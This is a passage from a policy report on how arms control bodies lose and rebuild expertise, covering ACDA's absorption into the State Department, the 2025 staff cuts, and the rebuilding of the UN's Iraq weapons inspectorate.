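| Wartime shipyards (Thompson) | 3–6% a month by Hidalgo's account, possibly zero | 48–69%, possibly all |
| Airliners (Benkard) | 4% a month | 61% |
| Ambulance crews (David and Brachet) | 30% a quarter | 24% |
| Architectural engineering | Virtually none | Nearly all |

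### Why factory rates transfer poorly

None of these rates applies directly to a risk agency, partly because policy work has no measure like hours per aircraft. A treaty may take ten years to negotiate, nobody negotiates the same one twice, and good advice can fail for reasons unrelated to the adviser.

Policy work also requires different skills. David and Brachet cite research in which people lose speed sooner than accuracy and forget most when a task follows a fixed sequence. Shipbuilding and ambulance work depend heavily on speed, whereas an arms control lawyer can usually take an afternoon to look something up. This difference and the result from the engineering firm both suggest that rates of forgetting measured in factories overstate forgetting in a policy office.

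But there is also reason to think the published rates are too low for an abolished agency, because all these organisations stayed open. Lockheed built at least four planes even in its worst year, and when a paramedic left, the remaining crews still knew some of what that person had known. After a closure, no colleagues remain. The engineering firm's result is therefore good evidence of what office workers remember while they keep doing the work, but very weak evidence of what is left four years after the office has shut.

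Risk agencies also hold knowledge that they seldom use. Broekema points out that years or even decades may pass before the lessons of one crisis are needed in the next, and that nobody practises them in the meantime.

No single value of λ fits such an agency. The studies support only the conclusion that long gaps and losing experienced people both do harm.

### Decay and dispersal

Benkard remarks that a firm can lose knowledge even though no individual in it has forgotten anything. A machinist whom Lockheed laid off still knew how to build an airliner, but Lockheed could no longer use that knowledge. This is dispersal, in which the knowledge still exists but the people who have it work elsewhere. Decay is the loss of the knowledge itself, as skills fade, people die and nobody can make sense of the files.

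The forgetting model combines dispersal and decay in one number, but they call for different remedies. An agency can reverse dispersal in months by rehiring, but after decay someone has to learn the work again. In the Mississippi data, most of the loss came from departures, so much of the missing experience presumably still existed at first, in paramedics who had moved to another company or career.

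Rehiring the people who hold an agency's institutional memory works only while they are alive, willing to return and current in their subject. All three become less likely over time. Former staff may become unwilling to return long before they retire, and Benkard notes that firms that expand again after layoffs often cannot get the same workers back.

It is easy to overlook how out of date a returning specialist's knowledge can be. When Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the L-1011, built in the same plants by the same workforce, only about 70 per cent of the experience with the older version carried over. Weapons programmes and technologies change far more in a decade than the L-1011 did, so a specialist who returns after ten years in another field will know the history well but the current situation less well.

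ACDA's work on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, shows what an agency can do while its institutional memory is intact. ACDA framed the American options and supplied staff support for the negotiations. In its 1992 assessment, *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, doubted that there would have been a signing ceremony without the agency's "prodding, technical expertise, and institutional memory".

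Nobody can test a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the centre, had once worked at ACDA. But the assessment also criticised the agency, calling it "a shadow of its former self" and listing the ways in which it had declined.

More than six years before the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) merged with the State Department, it had already lost its advantage in expertise in all but a few fields, including chemical disarmament. Over the previous decade, arms control expertise had spread through the executive branch, and many experienced people had left ACDA for other departments.

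When an abolished agency's experts move to other departments, the government can still reach their knowledge fairly easily, provided someone remembers whom to call. But those departments will not necessarily do the agency's work. The Stimson Center judged that the departments that remained after ACDA had a weak record on non-proliferation and carrying out treaties, even though they now employed many of its experts. This also counts against the claim that ACDA merely duplicated their work.

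### The roles that nobody wrote down

Institutional memory should be easiest to keep when a department absorbs an agency, because the people and the files both move. After absorbing ACDA in April 1999, the State Department created one bureau for arms control and another for non-proliferation, and in 2000 it split off a third for verification because Congress was worried about that function. But according to GAO's *State Department* (2009), the department never completed the section of its Foreign Affairs Manual that would have defined the bureaus' roles.

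The State Department's inspector general pointed out the gap in 2004, and also found unclear lines of authority, competition between offices, and confusion over which bureau handled South Asia and North Korea. State then merged the three bureaus into two, in a reorganisation that affected 440 employees. A member of the panel in charge told GAO that the lack of an up-to-date manual had hindered the panel's decisions about who should do what. Six years after ACDA was merged into State, the officials rearranging its old functions had no agreed description of them to start from.

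Soon after the reorganisation, a study for State found duplicated work in 14 offices, on subjects including chemical weapons, missile defence and bioterrorism. The missing pages were probably not the only cause. Some former officials pointed out that the bureaus also described their missions in annual plans, so the information was partly available. The inspector general had also reported that State could not yet agree on the wording, which suggests that the bureaus were still disputing the boundaries and had not simply forgotten to record them.

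An argument is worth recording even if it is unsettled. The people who divided the work in 1999 knew what they had intended and where they disagreed, but this became harder to reconstruct as each of them left. Rehiring brought back some of the knowledge. In 2008, 7 of the 38 contract employees in the two new bureaus had been on the staff of the three old ones in 2004.

GAO advises merging organisations to list who knows what so that they can exchange knowledge. It judged that State had not followed the part of its advice that includes this step. GAO also warns that large reorganisations can take five to seven years to complete, so State began its second about when the first should have been stabilising.

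In June 2008 the State Department assured Congress that it would add the missing roles to the manual. By July 2009, ten years after the merger, it had not done so. It then accepted GAO's recommendation and again promised to add them.

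## Cleared specialists

Former staff can bring back some of the old agency's knowledge, but a rebuilt agency also needs newcomers. Turning a newcomer into a cleared specialist takes about four years if they already have the right education, and about nine if not. A bigger budget shortens this by only a few months.

### From graduate to specialist

Educating specialists takes the longest. Arms control offices need physicists, chemists and missile engineers as well as lawyers and diplomats, and a doctorate in science usually takes five or six years after a first degree. An adviser on chemical and biological weapons whom the State Department laid off in July 2025 had a doctorate and more than eight years at the department, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2025). An agency can't speed up a doctorate, but it can pay enough to attract someone who already has one. That person may well come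 from a government laboratory or another department, which then loses a specialist.

Recruitment takes perhaps three months. The US government's target for filling a post is 80 days, though agencies often miss it.

Vetting usually takes longer than recruitment. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does most American background checks, needed about eight months on average for a new top secret clearance in early 2025. The State Department runs its own checks, so this is only a rough guide to what an arms control bureau would face. UK Security Vetting aimed to complete Developed Vetting, the level that gives regular access to top secret material, in about 95 days, but in 2022 it missed that target in most cases. British waiting times may have changed since.

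More investigators can shorten the queue, and an agency can sometimes give a recruit unclassified work or temporary access in the meantime. Under a long-standing American rule, former staff who have been out of cleared work for less than two years can usually return without a full new investigation.

The next step is an apprenticeship, working beside experienced people on a live negotiation or inspection. Three years is a reasonable minimum, but the time depends on events outside the agency's control. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, normally review it every five years. They last did so in 2026, so someone who joins now may wait until about 2031 to work on a review. Mock inspections and old negotiating records help, but they don't teach a newcomer how a real foreign delegation behaves when stalling.

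Finally, the agency has to keep the people it has trained. John Holum, ACDA's last director, explains in *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again* why the State Department finds this hard. Its career staff are either Foreign Service officers, diplomats who change posts about every three years, or civil servants, who usually stay in one field. The department tends to assume that a good diplomat can master any subject, so it expects its scientists to draft talking points and answer questions, and seldom lets them lead talks or run offices. Diplomats who spend years on arms control often see their careers stall.

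Holum thinks an expert can learn to negotiate more easily than a diplomat on a three-year posting can learn arms control. This is plausible, though Holum also names four Foreign Service officers who contributed "decisively" to arms control. They had stayed with the subject long enough to master it, which suggests that the length of a person's posting matters more than their service.

| Step | Rough duration | What money can do |
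|---|---|---|
| Education | 5–6 years for a doctorate | Attract people who already have one |
| Recruitment | 3 months | Shorten it somewhat |
| Vetting | About 8 months in the US; a target of about 3 months in the UK | Shorten it, by paying for more investigators |
| Apprenticeship | 3 years or more, once there is live work | Very little |
| Career | 10–20 years | Pay for senior posts and promotions |

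### A worked example

Suppose a government decides in January 2027 to rebuild an office of 14 specialists, five of whom remain. It needs nine more and can find candidates who have just finished their doctorates.

At American speeds, the recruits have offers by the end of March and clearances by the end of November 2027. If they then spend three years as apprentices, they are ready at the end of November 2030, 47 months after the decision. If the government spends heavily and halves the time for recruitment and vetting, it saves five and a half months, about 12 per cent of the total. If it has to put the candidates through their doctorates first, they won't be ready until late 2035.

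This assumes that five experienced specialists can train nine recruits at once. If each specialist can take only one apprentice at a time, five recruits are ready in 2030 and the other four can start only then, so the office is not complete until late 2033. An office with no experienced staff can't start training unless it borrows or rehires some.

Some recruits will also leave before they are ready. The State Department's civil service lost about 8 per cent of its staff a year in the mid-2000s. At that rate, 22 per cent of the recruits would be gone after three years, so the office would have to hire 12 people to end up with nine. If 12 per cent left each year, it would have to hire 14. After ten years, 43 per cent of recruits would remain at the lower rate and 28 per cent at the higher one.

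Rehiring former specialists is much faster. One who left recently enough to keep a clearance could be back at work in about three months, and one who needs full vetting could be back in about eleven. Neither would need another apprenticeship, but both would have to catch up on what has changed.

### What the 2009 audit counted

The most detailed staffing figures for ACDA's old functions come from GAO's 2009 audit. They compare the State Department's arms control, non-proliferation and verification bureaus in October 2004 with the two bureaus that had replaced them by November 2008. Because the figures cover this later merger, they don't show how many specialists left when ACDA was abolished in 1999.

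| | Before the 2005–06 merger | After it |
|---|---|---|
| All positions | 440 | 434 |
| Foreign Service positions | 48 | 43 |
| Vacant Foreign Service positions | 17% | 28% |
| Vacant civil service positions | 10% | 17% |
| Senior executives | 27 | 20 |
| Staff on strategic arms talks with Russia | 22 | 4 |
| Staff on multilateral arms control | 28 | 18 |

The verification bureau gained 17 positions and the newly merged bureau had 23 fewer than its two predecessors, so the total fell by only about 1 per cent. But many more of the positions were empty. GAO's vacancy rates imply that the number of Foreign Service officers and civil servants actually at work fell by 11 per cent, from about 322 to about 286.

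Even the number of people at work may not reveal a serious loss in one office. State officials told GAO that the office overseeing the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had lost 9 of its 14 staff, a loss that would barely change the total for a department of thousands. It limited the office's ability to track the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

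The fall from 22 to 4 in staff working on strategic arms talks with Russia is weaker evidence of lost expertise, though it looks even worse. A senior official who had helped run the merger gave the figure as proof of successful streamlining, since one office was now doing the work of three. State had also moved responsibility for carrying out existing strategic treaties to the verification bureau, so some of the expertise had probably moved there too.

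The inspector general found that before the merger, some staff in the arms control bureau were embarrassed by how little they had to do, while the non-proliferation bureau was overworked. Merging the two might have fixed this imbalance, but several of the non-proliferation offices still had heavy workloads afterwards.

Low promotion rates help to explain why the bureaus struggled to attract diplomats. In 2004 and 2005, about 12 per cent of Foreign Service officers in the non-proliferation bureau were promoted each year, compared with 40 per cent in bureaus handling regions such as Europe. Between 2006 and 2008, the merged bureau had only two promotions among its Foreign Service officers. State objected that promotion depends on five years of performance, not just the current post. That is a fair point about any one officer, but an ambitious diplomat choosing a next job would still have noticed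 the gap. State also blamed the vacancies partly on the need to send people to Iraq and Afghanistan.

How the managers ran the merger probably also mattered. The Arms Control Association's *Reorganization Run Amok*, which sides firmly with the career staff, reports that the panel in charge looked beyond the bureaus' own civil servants to fill the top jobs in five of the 12 new offices. It passed over several people with more than 20 years of experience, and some office heads lost that rank. Many experienced officers then left. In fiscal 2006, 12 per cent of the merged bureau's civil servants retired or moved elsewhere, the highest rate in five years. GAO thought staff's lack of confidence in the process may have contributed.

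The same account concedes that it was too early to identify any specific harm. It predicted that the damage would accumulate in small increments. A negotiation with Russia three years later was the first serious test of that prediction.

### Who negotiated New START

Those talks opened in spring 2009, and the two presidents signed New START, a treaty limiting each country's long-range nuclear weapons, in April 2010. The Senate approved it that December. From the staffing figures alone, one would have expected the United States to be badly prepared, but even Holum, who thinks ACDA's merger into the State Department failed, calls President Obama's arms control team "exceptional" and counts the treaty among its major achievements.

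Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American delegation, had worked on Russia at the National Security Council and on non-proliferation at the Department of Energy in the 1990s, then run a think tank's Moscow office. Ted Warner, who represented the Pentagon, had been an assistant secretary of defense under President Clinton. Marcie Ries, also a senior member, was a career diplomat and former ambassador to Albania. So the senior negotiators came partly from people who had left government and partly from departments that the 2005–06 merger had not affected.

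Gottemoeller was also the assistant secretary in charge of the verification bureau, which had grown in the merger. The bureau had 143 positions in 2008, and its staff were still carrying out the 1991 START treaty, which expired in December 2009. The United States therefore had people who had recently inspected Russian missile bases and knew which of the old treaty's rules had worked.

The verification bureau managed this before the State Department's manual described its role. GAO later recorded that the department added the description in February 2011, ten months after the presidents signed the treaty and almost 12 years after ACDA closed. Experienced staff can evidently work without a written description of their bureau's role, at least for a while.

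New START is good evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the audit. It shows that an absorbed agency's expertise can survive for a decade, and that a new administration can assemble a strong team from it within months. But the administration drew on existing specialists rather than training new ones, in the field where the United States had the most specialists. New START shows little about the office that had lost 9 of its 14 staff, because that office worked on different treaties.

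In Holum's view, the department was by 2013 rapidly losing ACDA's technical expertise through retirements, "frustrated departures" and slow recruitment. Holum also doubted that anyone could re-create the general counsel's office, whose staff had kept an exhaustive record of past negotiations and knew the terms of every agreement. As the former head of ACDA, Holum had reason to regret its loss, but had also helped to design the merger and had hoped it would work.

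### The 2025 merger

In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a plan to cut the State Department's domestic staff by 15 per cent and merge its arms control and non-proliferation bureaus. The plan repeated a 2005 merger that the Obama administration had partly reversed in 2010, when it moved several offices back to the verification bureau and added "arms control" to that bureau's name. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, counts four earlier reshuffles since the late 1990s.

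Daryl Kimball runs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for arms control agreements. He warned in an article that one assistant secretary would have to do the work of two, and that the under secretary above them would have less time for nuclear matters after taking on drugs and terrorism. He also reported officials' concern that job cuts and retirements could reduce the specialised expertise that senior decision-makers depend on.

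In *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration’s Plans*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, the former State Department officials Schwartz and Wier (2025) took a different view of the merger, though not of the job cuts. They argued that a single assistant secretary would do no harm, because the real obstacle to arms control was that Russia and China did not want it. Foreigners, and even other American officials, found it hard to see why both bureaus had offices for biological weapons and for multilateral nuclear affairs. A larger group of bureaus would control more money and foreign aid, so it would be harder for the rest of the department to ignore. In time it might also attract better diplomats, which would help with the promotion problem GAO had found.

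Schwartz and Wier added that how well the department funded and supported its specialists would matter much more than whether it merged the bureaus. They published this on 18 June 2025, and the department laid off more than 1,350 people on 11 July.

Of these, 1,107 were civil servants, according to TRT World's *Will the State Department's loss of seasoned diplomats diminish America's global sway?*. That is about 80 per cent of the total, which matters because most arms control specialists are civil servants. In 2008 the two bureaus had 307 civil service positions and only 43 Foreign Service positions.

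The cuts removed the entire Multilateral Nuclear Affairs team, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Laureates Agree* (2025). The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, wrote in *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025) that nobody was left with the experience to guide American work at the UN's disarmament meetings. The laid-off weapons adviser told The Foreign Service Journal that their office still existed because of a law but had lost virtually all its working-level posts. If so, the office is a small version of the Office of Technology Assessment, with legal authority but hardly anyone to use it.

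All of these witnesses opposed the cuts or lost their jobs in them. The department's account is very different. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary in charge, told a Senate committee in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (2026) that the two old bureaus had often been at odds and now worked together. He testified that in just over six months the merged bureau had brought one agreement on civil nuclear cooperation into force and finished negotiating five more.

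Those agreements took real work and suggest that the bureau kept a fair number of capable people. But American law sets out most of what such an agreement must contain, and the partner usually wants American reactors or fuel, so the agreements are a poor test of whether the bureau could negotiate limits on a rival's weapons. Some of the talks also probably began under the old bureaus.

By late 2026 the losses had spread beyond the original layoffs. The Senior Foreign Service, the top ranks of American diplomacy, had shrunk from about 1,200 people in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says*. This figure covers the whole department, so it doesn't show how many arms control experts left, but it means fewer experienced diplomats are available to lead a delegation.

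The Department of Energy, which helped supply the New START team, has lost people too. Newhouse (2026), in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*, reports GAO's finding that staff losses at the department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after nuclear weapons and materials, had more than erased its recent hiring gains.

In July 2026, Democratic lawmakers promoted a bill to reverse the losses by letting Foreign Service officers whom the Trump administration had pushed out rejoin without retaking the entrance test (Newhouse, 2026, *A year after State layoffs, ex-feds say U.S. is paying the price*). The bill would shorten only the recruitment step. It would help the diplomats, but most of the weapons specialists are civil servants, who never had to take the test.

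### Whether the United States could do it again

In September 2025 a group of Democratic lawmakers asked Rubio which of the department's remaining officials had experience negotiating with Russia or China. Their letter, which the Office of Rep. John Garamendi published, also asked whether the department would rehire experts with unique skills. The answers largely determine how quickly the government could staff another treaty.

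A determined administration could probably still find senior negotiators. Someone who was 40 when the presidents signed New START is now about 56, so many members of that delegation are still of working age. As in 2009, some have moved to think tanks, universities and laboratories, and the administration could bring a number of them back within a year.

The two-year clearance rule makes it better to rehire cleared specialists soon. Those who stopped cleared work when the department laid them off in the summer of 2025 will start to reach the limit in the summer of 2027. The government can still rehire them after that, but many will need full vetting first.

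The supporting staff would be harder to replace. A delegation depends on dozens of people at home who check each draft against intelligence, earlier treaties and the needs of the armed forces. In 2009 many of these staff already did similar work every day because the original START treaty was still in force. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, and its on-site inspections had stopped years earlier. Recruits therefore have no treaty in force on which to train.

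The handover between generations of specialists has also suffered. In The Foreign Service Journal (2025), a nuclear non-proliferation official who retired in March 2025 after 30 years describes learning from predecessors and then teaching successors. The layoffs came four months after the official's retirement party. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) lists among the losses "pre-negotiation capacity", the ability to work out what a government wants before talks begin.

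The United States could rehire veterans of its last agreement with Russia to work on a new one. The Trump administration also wants limits on China's nuclear weapons, but the United States has never negotiated such a treaty with China, so it has no veterans to rehire and whoever works on the first one will have to learn on the job.

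## How the Iraq weapons inspectorate was rebuilt

The United Nations built a weapons inspectorate for Iraq twice, first in 1991 and again from the end of 1999. The first, UNSCOM, borrowed its experts from governments and started inspecting within about two months. Its successor, UNMOVIC, hired and trained its own people and needed about eight months before it could carry out even limited inspections. Iraq then kept UNMOVIC out for more than two years.

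### UNSCOM's borrowed experts

The Security Council ordered the creation of UNSCOM on 3 April 1991, and the first team, sent to inspect chemical weapons, was in Iraq by June. No international system of on-site inspection yet existed for chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles, so UNSCOM had to develop one as it worked. According to UNMOVIC's official history, the *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), UNSCOM had no more than a dozen officers and experts at headquarters for the first few months.

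UNSCOM started quickly because the people it borrowed already knew the subject. Most were advisers to the disarmament talks in Geneva or scientists from defence laboratories. UNSCOM therefore avoided spending years training specialists, much as the United States did when it put together the New START delegation.

Between 1991 and 1993, however, the borrowed experts stayed for only a few months to a year, and most inspectors took part in only one or two inspections. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a chapter of the same history, describes the results. Newcomers spent much of their time learning about sites and Iraqi officials that earlier inspectors had known well. Some teams arrived at what they thought was a new site and then learned that UNSCOM colleagues from another discipline inspected it regularly. Governments also tended to send their best people at first and less experienced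 ones later.

Relying on a few governments also made it hard for UNSCOM to show that it was independent. Iraq accused it of collecting intelligence for the United States, banned American inspectors for a time and stopped cooperating altogether in 1998. Trevor Findlay, who ran a Canadian research centre on treaty compliance, argues in the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back* that Iraq used the spying allegations as an excuse to get rid of inspectors who had become too intrusive.

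Later events partly support Findlay. UNMOVIC paid its own staff and accepted intelligence from governments without giving any back. This independence took away one of Iraq's arguments against inspections, but Iraq still refused to let the inspectors in for almost three years. It agreed in 2002, when the Security Council was united and American and British forces were gathering nearby.

### Eight months of rebuilding and a long wait

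In March 1999 a panel led by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim recommended replacing UNSCOM with a fully independent body. The Security Council created UNMOVIC that December, and the secretary-general chose Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to run it.

| Date | Stage | Months since the Council created UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1999 | The Council creates UNMOVIC | 0 |
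| April 2000 | The Council approves UNMOVIC's organisational plan | 4 |
| August 2000 | UNMOVIC has 42 professional staff and has held one training course | 8 |
| March 2001 | More than 120 people have finished training | 15 |
| November 2002 | Inspections begin | 35 |
| March 2003 | The inspectors leave | 39 |

The first course took a month and had 44 participants of about 19 nationalities, according to UNMOVIC's *Second quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000). About half stayed in New York as core staff, and the rest went home as a reserve.

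Blix wanted to tell the Security Council that month that UNMOVIC was "now in a position to start activities in Iraq". The American, Russian, Chinese and French members of its advisory college got him to say only that it could plan and begin preparatory work. The Arms Control Association's *UNMOVIC Releases Modified Readiness Report* suggests that these members did not want to make a divided Council reopen the question of Iraq. Three days later, UNMOVIC announced anyway that it could already do some inspections. RFE/RL (2000) reported that an American official disagreed, saying UNMOVIC had more work to do.

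Eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate for rebuilding a small inspectorate, but not for the one that eventually went to Iraq. It is unclear how long the larger one would have taken, because UNMOVIC deliberately slowed down. In UNMOVIC's *Fourth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001), Blix explained that it made little sense to hire helicopters and large numbers of field staff while Iraq showed no sign of cooperating.

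UNMOVIC's independence also partly explains the eight months. When it needed a missile engineer, it had to find, hire and train one, whereas UNSCOM could ask a government for one.

During the wait, UNMOVIC's staff merged databases that UNSCOM had kept separately for each type of weapon, listed the unanswered questions about Iraq's weapons, and chose which sites to visit first. They also wrote a handbook for inspectors and sent a newsletter to people who had finished training and gone back to other jobs.

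Reading the old files took a surprisingly long time. In February 2001, more than a year after the Council created UNMOVIC, Blix reported that the new staff were still "gradually becoming familiar" with them. They worked full-time, and some of their colleagues had worked for UNSCOM. A successor without such colleagues would presumably have taken longer.

### 111 days in Iraq

On 8 November 2002 the Security Council threatened Iraq with serious consequences if it did not comply. UNMOVIC's first inspectors reached Baghdad less than three weeks later and started work two days after that. Over the next 111 days they carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites.

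Those three weeks show how fast a prepared inspectorate can deploy, not how fast a government or the UN can rebuild one, because UNMOVIC had by then been hiring and training for almost three years. Iraq also blocked none of the sites UNMOVIC wanted to visit, probably because it feared an invasion. UNSCOM had often faced delays and refusals, so the two bodies' inspection rates are not a fair comparison of their skill.

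The inspectors first had to restore the baseline. Until mid-January 2003 they mainly visited sites that Iraq had declared, to see how the equipment, staff and activities had changed since 1998. They then began following up leads, so the first phase took about seven of the sixteen weeks of inspections. UNMOVIC had been planning this work since the summer of 2000 but could not carry it out from New York.

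Only part of that time was lost because of the gap. Inspectors also used the early visits to test whether Iraq would cooperate, and they would have had to check Iraq's new declaration of 7 December in any case. But the inspectorate had only sixteen weeks, so seven weeks mattered a lot. When UNMOVIC left, it had visited just seven sites in the southern third of the country, interviewed few of the scientists on its list and installed none of the equipment for long-term monitoring.

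Other governments also could no longer tell what was happening in Iraq after the inspectors left. *Enforcing WMD Treaties* (Rosenberg 2004) cites a New York Times investigation in which American officials said they had to extrapolate from what they had known in 1998. One of them compared the inspectors' departure to losing GPS.

UNMOVIC also ran short of experienced people. It had planned to rotate its experts between inspecting in Iraq and analysing the results in New York, but the inspection and analysis divisions competed for the few who could lead a team or write a report for the Security Council. Training courses had produced plenty of qualified inspectors, but they needed more time in the field to gain experience.

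The inspectors discovered that Iraq had worked on banned missiles between 1999 and 2002, while they were absent. These included the Al Samoud 2, which could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. UNMOVIC destroyed dozens of the missiles before it had to leave, according to UN News' *Iraq*.

Continuous monitoring seems to have deterred Iraq better than occasional inspections did. According to UNMOVIC's history, Iraq hid missile projects in 1992 and 1993, when UNSCOM was already making visits. Iraq stopped those projects once regular monitoring was fully running. UNMOVIC concludes that inspections had deterred Iraq, but its claim that Iraq did banned missile work "only" while the inspectors were away is slightly too strong, given these earlier projects.

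But Iraq did not revive its chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programmes during the same four years, so the absence of inspectors can't be the whole explanation. Rosenberg gives much of the credit to sanctions, along with corruption and internal strife. Missiles may have been different because the Security Council let Iraq keep short-range ones. Iraq therefore still had engineers and factories that could extend their range when nobody was checking.

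### Which inheritance saved the most time

UNMOVIC took over all of UNSCOM's assets, and changed a good deal of what it found.

| | Inherited from UNSCOM | New in UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| People | Perhaps a third of the experienced staff | UN contracts and a trained roster |
| Records | Files from more than seven years of inspections | A single central database |
| Methods | No-notice inspections, interviews and document searches | A handbook, written procedures and weeks of training |
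| Structure | Sections for each type of weapon | More mixed teams, and a separate division for analysis |
| Equipment | The base in Baghdad | UNMOVIC's own detectors and commercial satellite images |

The archive probably saved the most time. UNSCOM had already inspected 323 of the 411 sites, so UNMOVIC knew what had been there and what to ask about. Without the files, it would first have had to work out where to look. Much of the information was irreplaceable because UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of many of the weapons and Iraq had secretly destroyed others.

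UNSCOM's archive was valuable even though it was poorly kept. UNMOVIC admits that neither it nor UNSCOM ever had a reliable system for registering and finding material, and that some documents were lost, misplaced or stolen.

The remaining staff were almost as important to the rebuilding as the files. They knew which Iraqi statements had proved false and could teach what the files left out. Peter Prosser, who led UNMOVIC's analysis of biological weapons, used to ask the British inspector David Kelly to speak to new teams. Prosser told The Herald that the teams could learn more from Kelly in an hour and a half than from Prosser himself in a week and a half.

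The ranking depends on how long UNMOVIC had to wait to enter Iraq. If Iraq had let it in during the autumn of 2000, the new recruits would hardly have begun reading the files, and the people who remembered the earlier inspections would have been more useful than the archive.

UNSCOM's methods saved UNMOVIC less time, because UNSCOM had worked out the basic ones within months and UNMOVIC rewrote many of them. One good method, including a professional photographer on the team, was dropped after UNSCOM's early inspections. Later UNSCOM teams, and then UNMOVIC's, left the pictures to inspectors with very little training, and some of the photographs were so blurred or badly labelled that analysts could hardly use them.

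### The roster and the plans for a permanent body

After the invasion, UNMOVIC could no longer inspect, but it kept its inspectorate ready to work. Its Baghdad base remained usable until August 2003, when a bomb destroyed much of the Canal Hotel, the UN's headquarters there, UN News reported.

By then, UNMOVIC's main asset was its roster of trained experts who had jobs in government, industry and universities but had agreed to serve at short notice. The roster grew from about 120 people in early 2001 to more than 350 by March 2006. Over 300 of them had confirmed that they were still available, three years after the last inspection. Confirming availability is easier than deploying to a war zone, but the response suggests that an organisation can keep a dispersed workforce together if it stays in touch and keeps offering training.

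The roster also gave UNMOVIC access to skills that weapons specialists lack. Ewen Buchanan, its former spokesman, recalled that some of the world's best weapons inspectors once visited an Iraqi plant that supposedly made protein from single-celled organisms. Experts in that industry would have seen within five minutes that the plant was not set up to make it.

Several people proposed making the inspectorate permanent. Rosenberg, who chaired a scientists' working group on biological and chemical weapons, wanted a commission with 30 to 35 inspectors and technical experts, fewer than 20 support staff and a large roster. At the time, UNMOVIC could send its own inspectors within 24 hours and mobilise the roster in one or two weeks, so the commission could have acted almost at once. France and Sweden led the diplomatic effort, and the United Kingdom later joined them.

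Terence Taylor, a former UNSCOM chief inspector, made a more modest proposal in *Building on the Experience* (2004). He suggested that the UN keep a small staff, the archive and the roster, and use them only when the Security Council ordered a special investigation. Findlay preferred to move all of UNMOVIC's capabilities into a new agency that could also carry out inspections at a country's own request.

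None of these plans would have cost much. UNMOVIC spent about $12 million a year while idle, with 60 people at headquarters. At the same cost per person, Rosenberg's commission would have needed roughly $10 million a year. UNMOVIC spent about $80 million in the year that included its inspections. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led body that searched for weapons after the invasion, spent $300 million in its first three months. It had far more people and worked in more dangerous conditions, but it did not overturn UNMOVIC's main findings.

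Iraqi oil had funded UNMOVIC, and no other country was going to pay for its own inspection in the same way. Supporters never agreed on who would replace that money, though the amount was small, or on whether the commission should answer to the Security Council, where any permanent member could use its veto to protect itself and its allies.

Critics also doubted that other countries would admit the inspectors. Iraq had done so only under threat of attack, and Iran, Syria or North Korea might refuse. Rosenberg replied that a refusal would increase suspicion and could lead to sanctions. That seems optimistic, since Iraq was already under sanctions when it kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years. But the objection applies mainly to a large agency that expects regular work. It is a weak reason to disband a roster whose members earned nothing from the UN until it called them.

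Taylor pointed out that scientific knowledge would go out of date, especially in biotechnology. He proposed keeping permanent staff for procedures and institutional memory, and regularly replacing the outside scientists. This is sensible, but recruitment and training would never end, which would make the roster a little more expensive than it looked.

France supported a permanent body but worried that training people from dozens of countries could spread the knowledge needed to make weapons. UNMOVIC wanted to recruit broadly to show that it was impartial, so it could not have removed this risk without recruiting less broadly.

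The plans failed mainly because the United States did not want them. In early 2004 it refused to discuss a permanent body until its own search of Iraq was over, and it later favoured simply closing UNMOVIC. The Security Council's other members disagreed about whether UNMOVIC should first give a final verdict on Iraq's weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Security Council Ends UNMOVIC* reports that Demetrius Perricos, Blix's successor, told the Council on the day of the June 2007 closure vote that more than 350 missile engines might still be in Iraq.

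### What was left after the second closure

By the summer of 2007 UNMOVIC had 14 employees, who were mainly sorting the archive. When the office closed the following February, only three support staff stayed on, for another three months, according to Security Council Report's *Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2008). Buchanan went to the UN's disarmament office. The IAEA was due to receive the surveillance cameras, and some other equipment was meant for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical sites worldwide.

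The files went into secure storage in New York, in boxes that would stretch 1.5 kilometres end to end. The files include instructions for making VX nerve agent and turning anthrax into a weapon. A committee of three senior UN officials considers requests to see the sealed parts early and makes a recommendation to the Security Council.

A future inspectorate would probably get permission to read the records, but it would have no veterans on staff to explain them. UNMOVIC's published history of more than 1,000 pages would help, but UNMOVIC removed many of the technical details because they could help someone build a weapon. Inspectors would need some of those details to recognise one.

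Nobody took over the roster of inspectors. Buchanan predicted that it would "wither" without new training and regular contact. The last inspections were more than 23 years ago, so even a complete list of names would be of limited use today.

Some of the experience survived. In 2013 the UN sent a mission to Syria to investigate reports of chemical attacks. Its leader was Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist who had been a chief inspector for UNSCOM and later advised UNMOVIC. The other experts came from the OPCW and the World Health Organization. Some of them may have worked in Iraq too, but the UN found them through organisations that were still operating. The mission reported less than a month after the August attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta that rockets had delivered the nerve agent sarin.

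In 2004 Rosenberg expected a mission assembled by the UN secretary-general to be slow and clumsy, because its members would never have worked together. This was too pessimistic for chemical weapons, since the OPCW had its own trained inspectors. No comparable body exists for biological weapons or missiles, so an inspectorate for either would have to start much as UNSCOM did in 1991, by asking governments to lend it experts.

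## Trusted foreign counterparts

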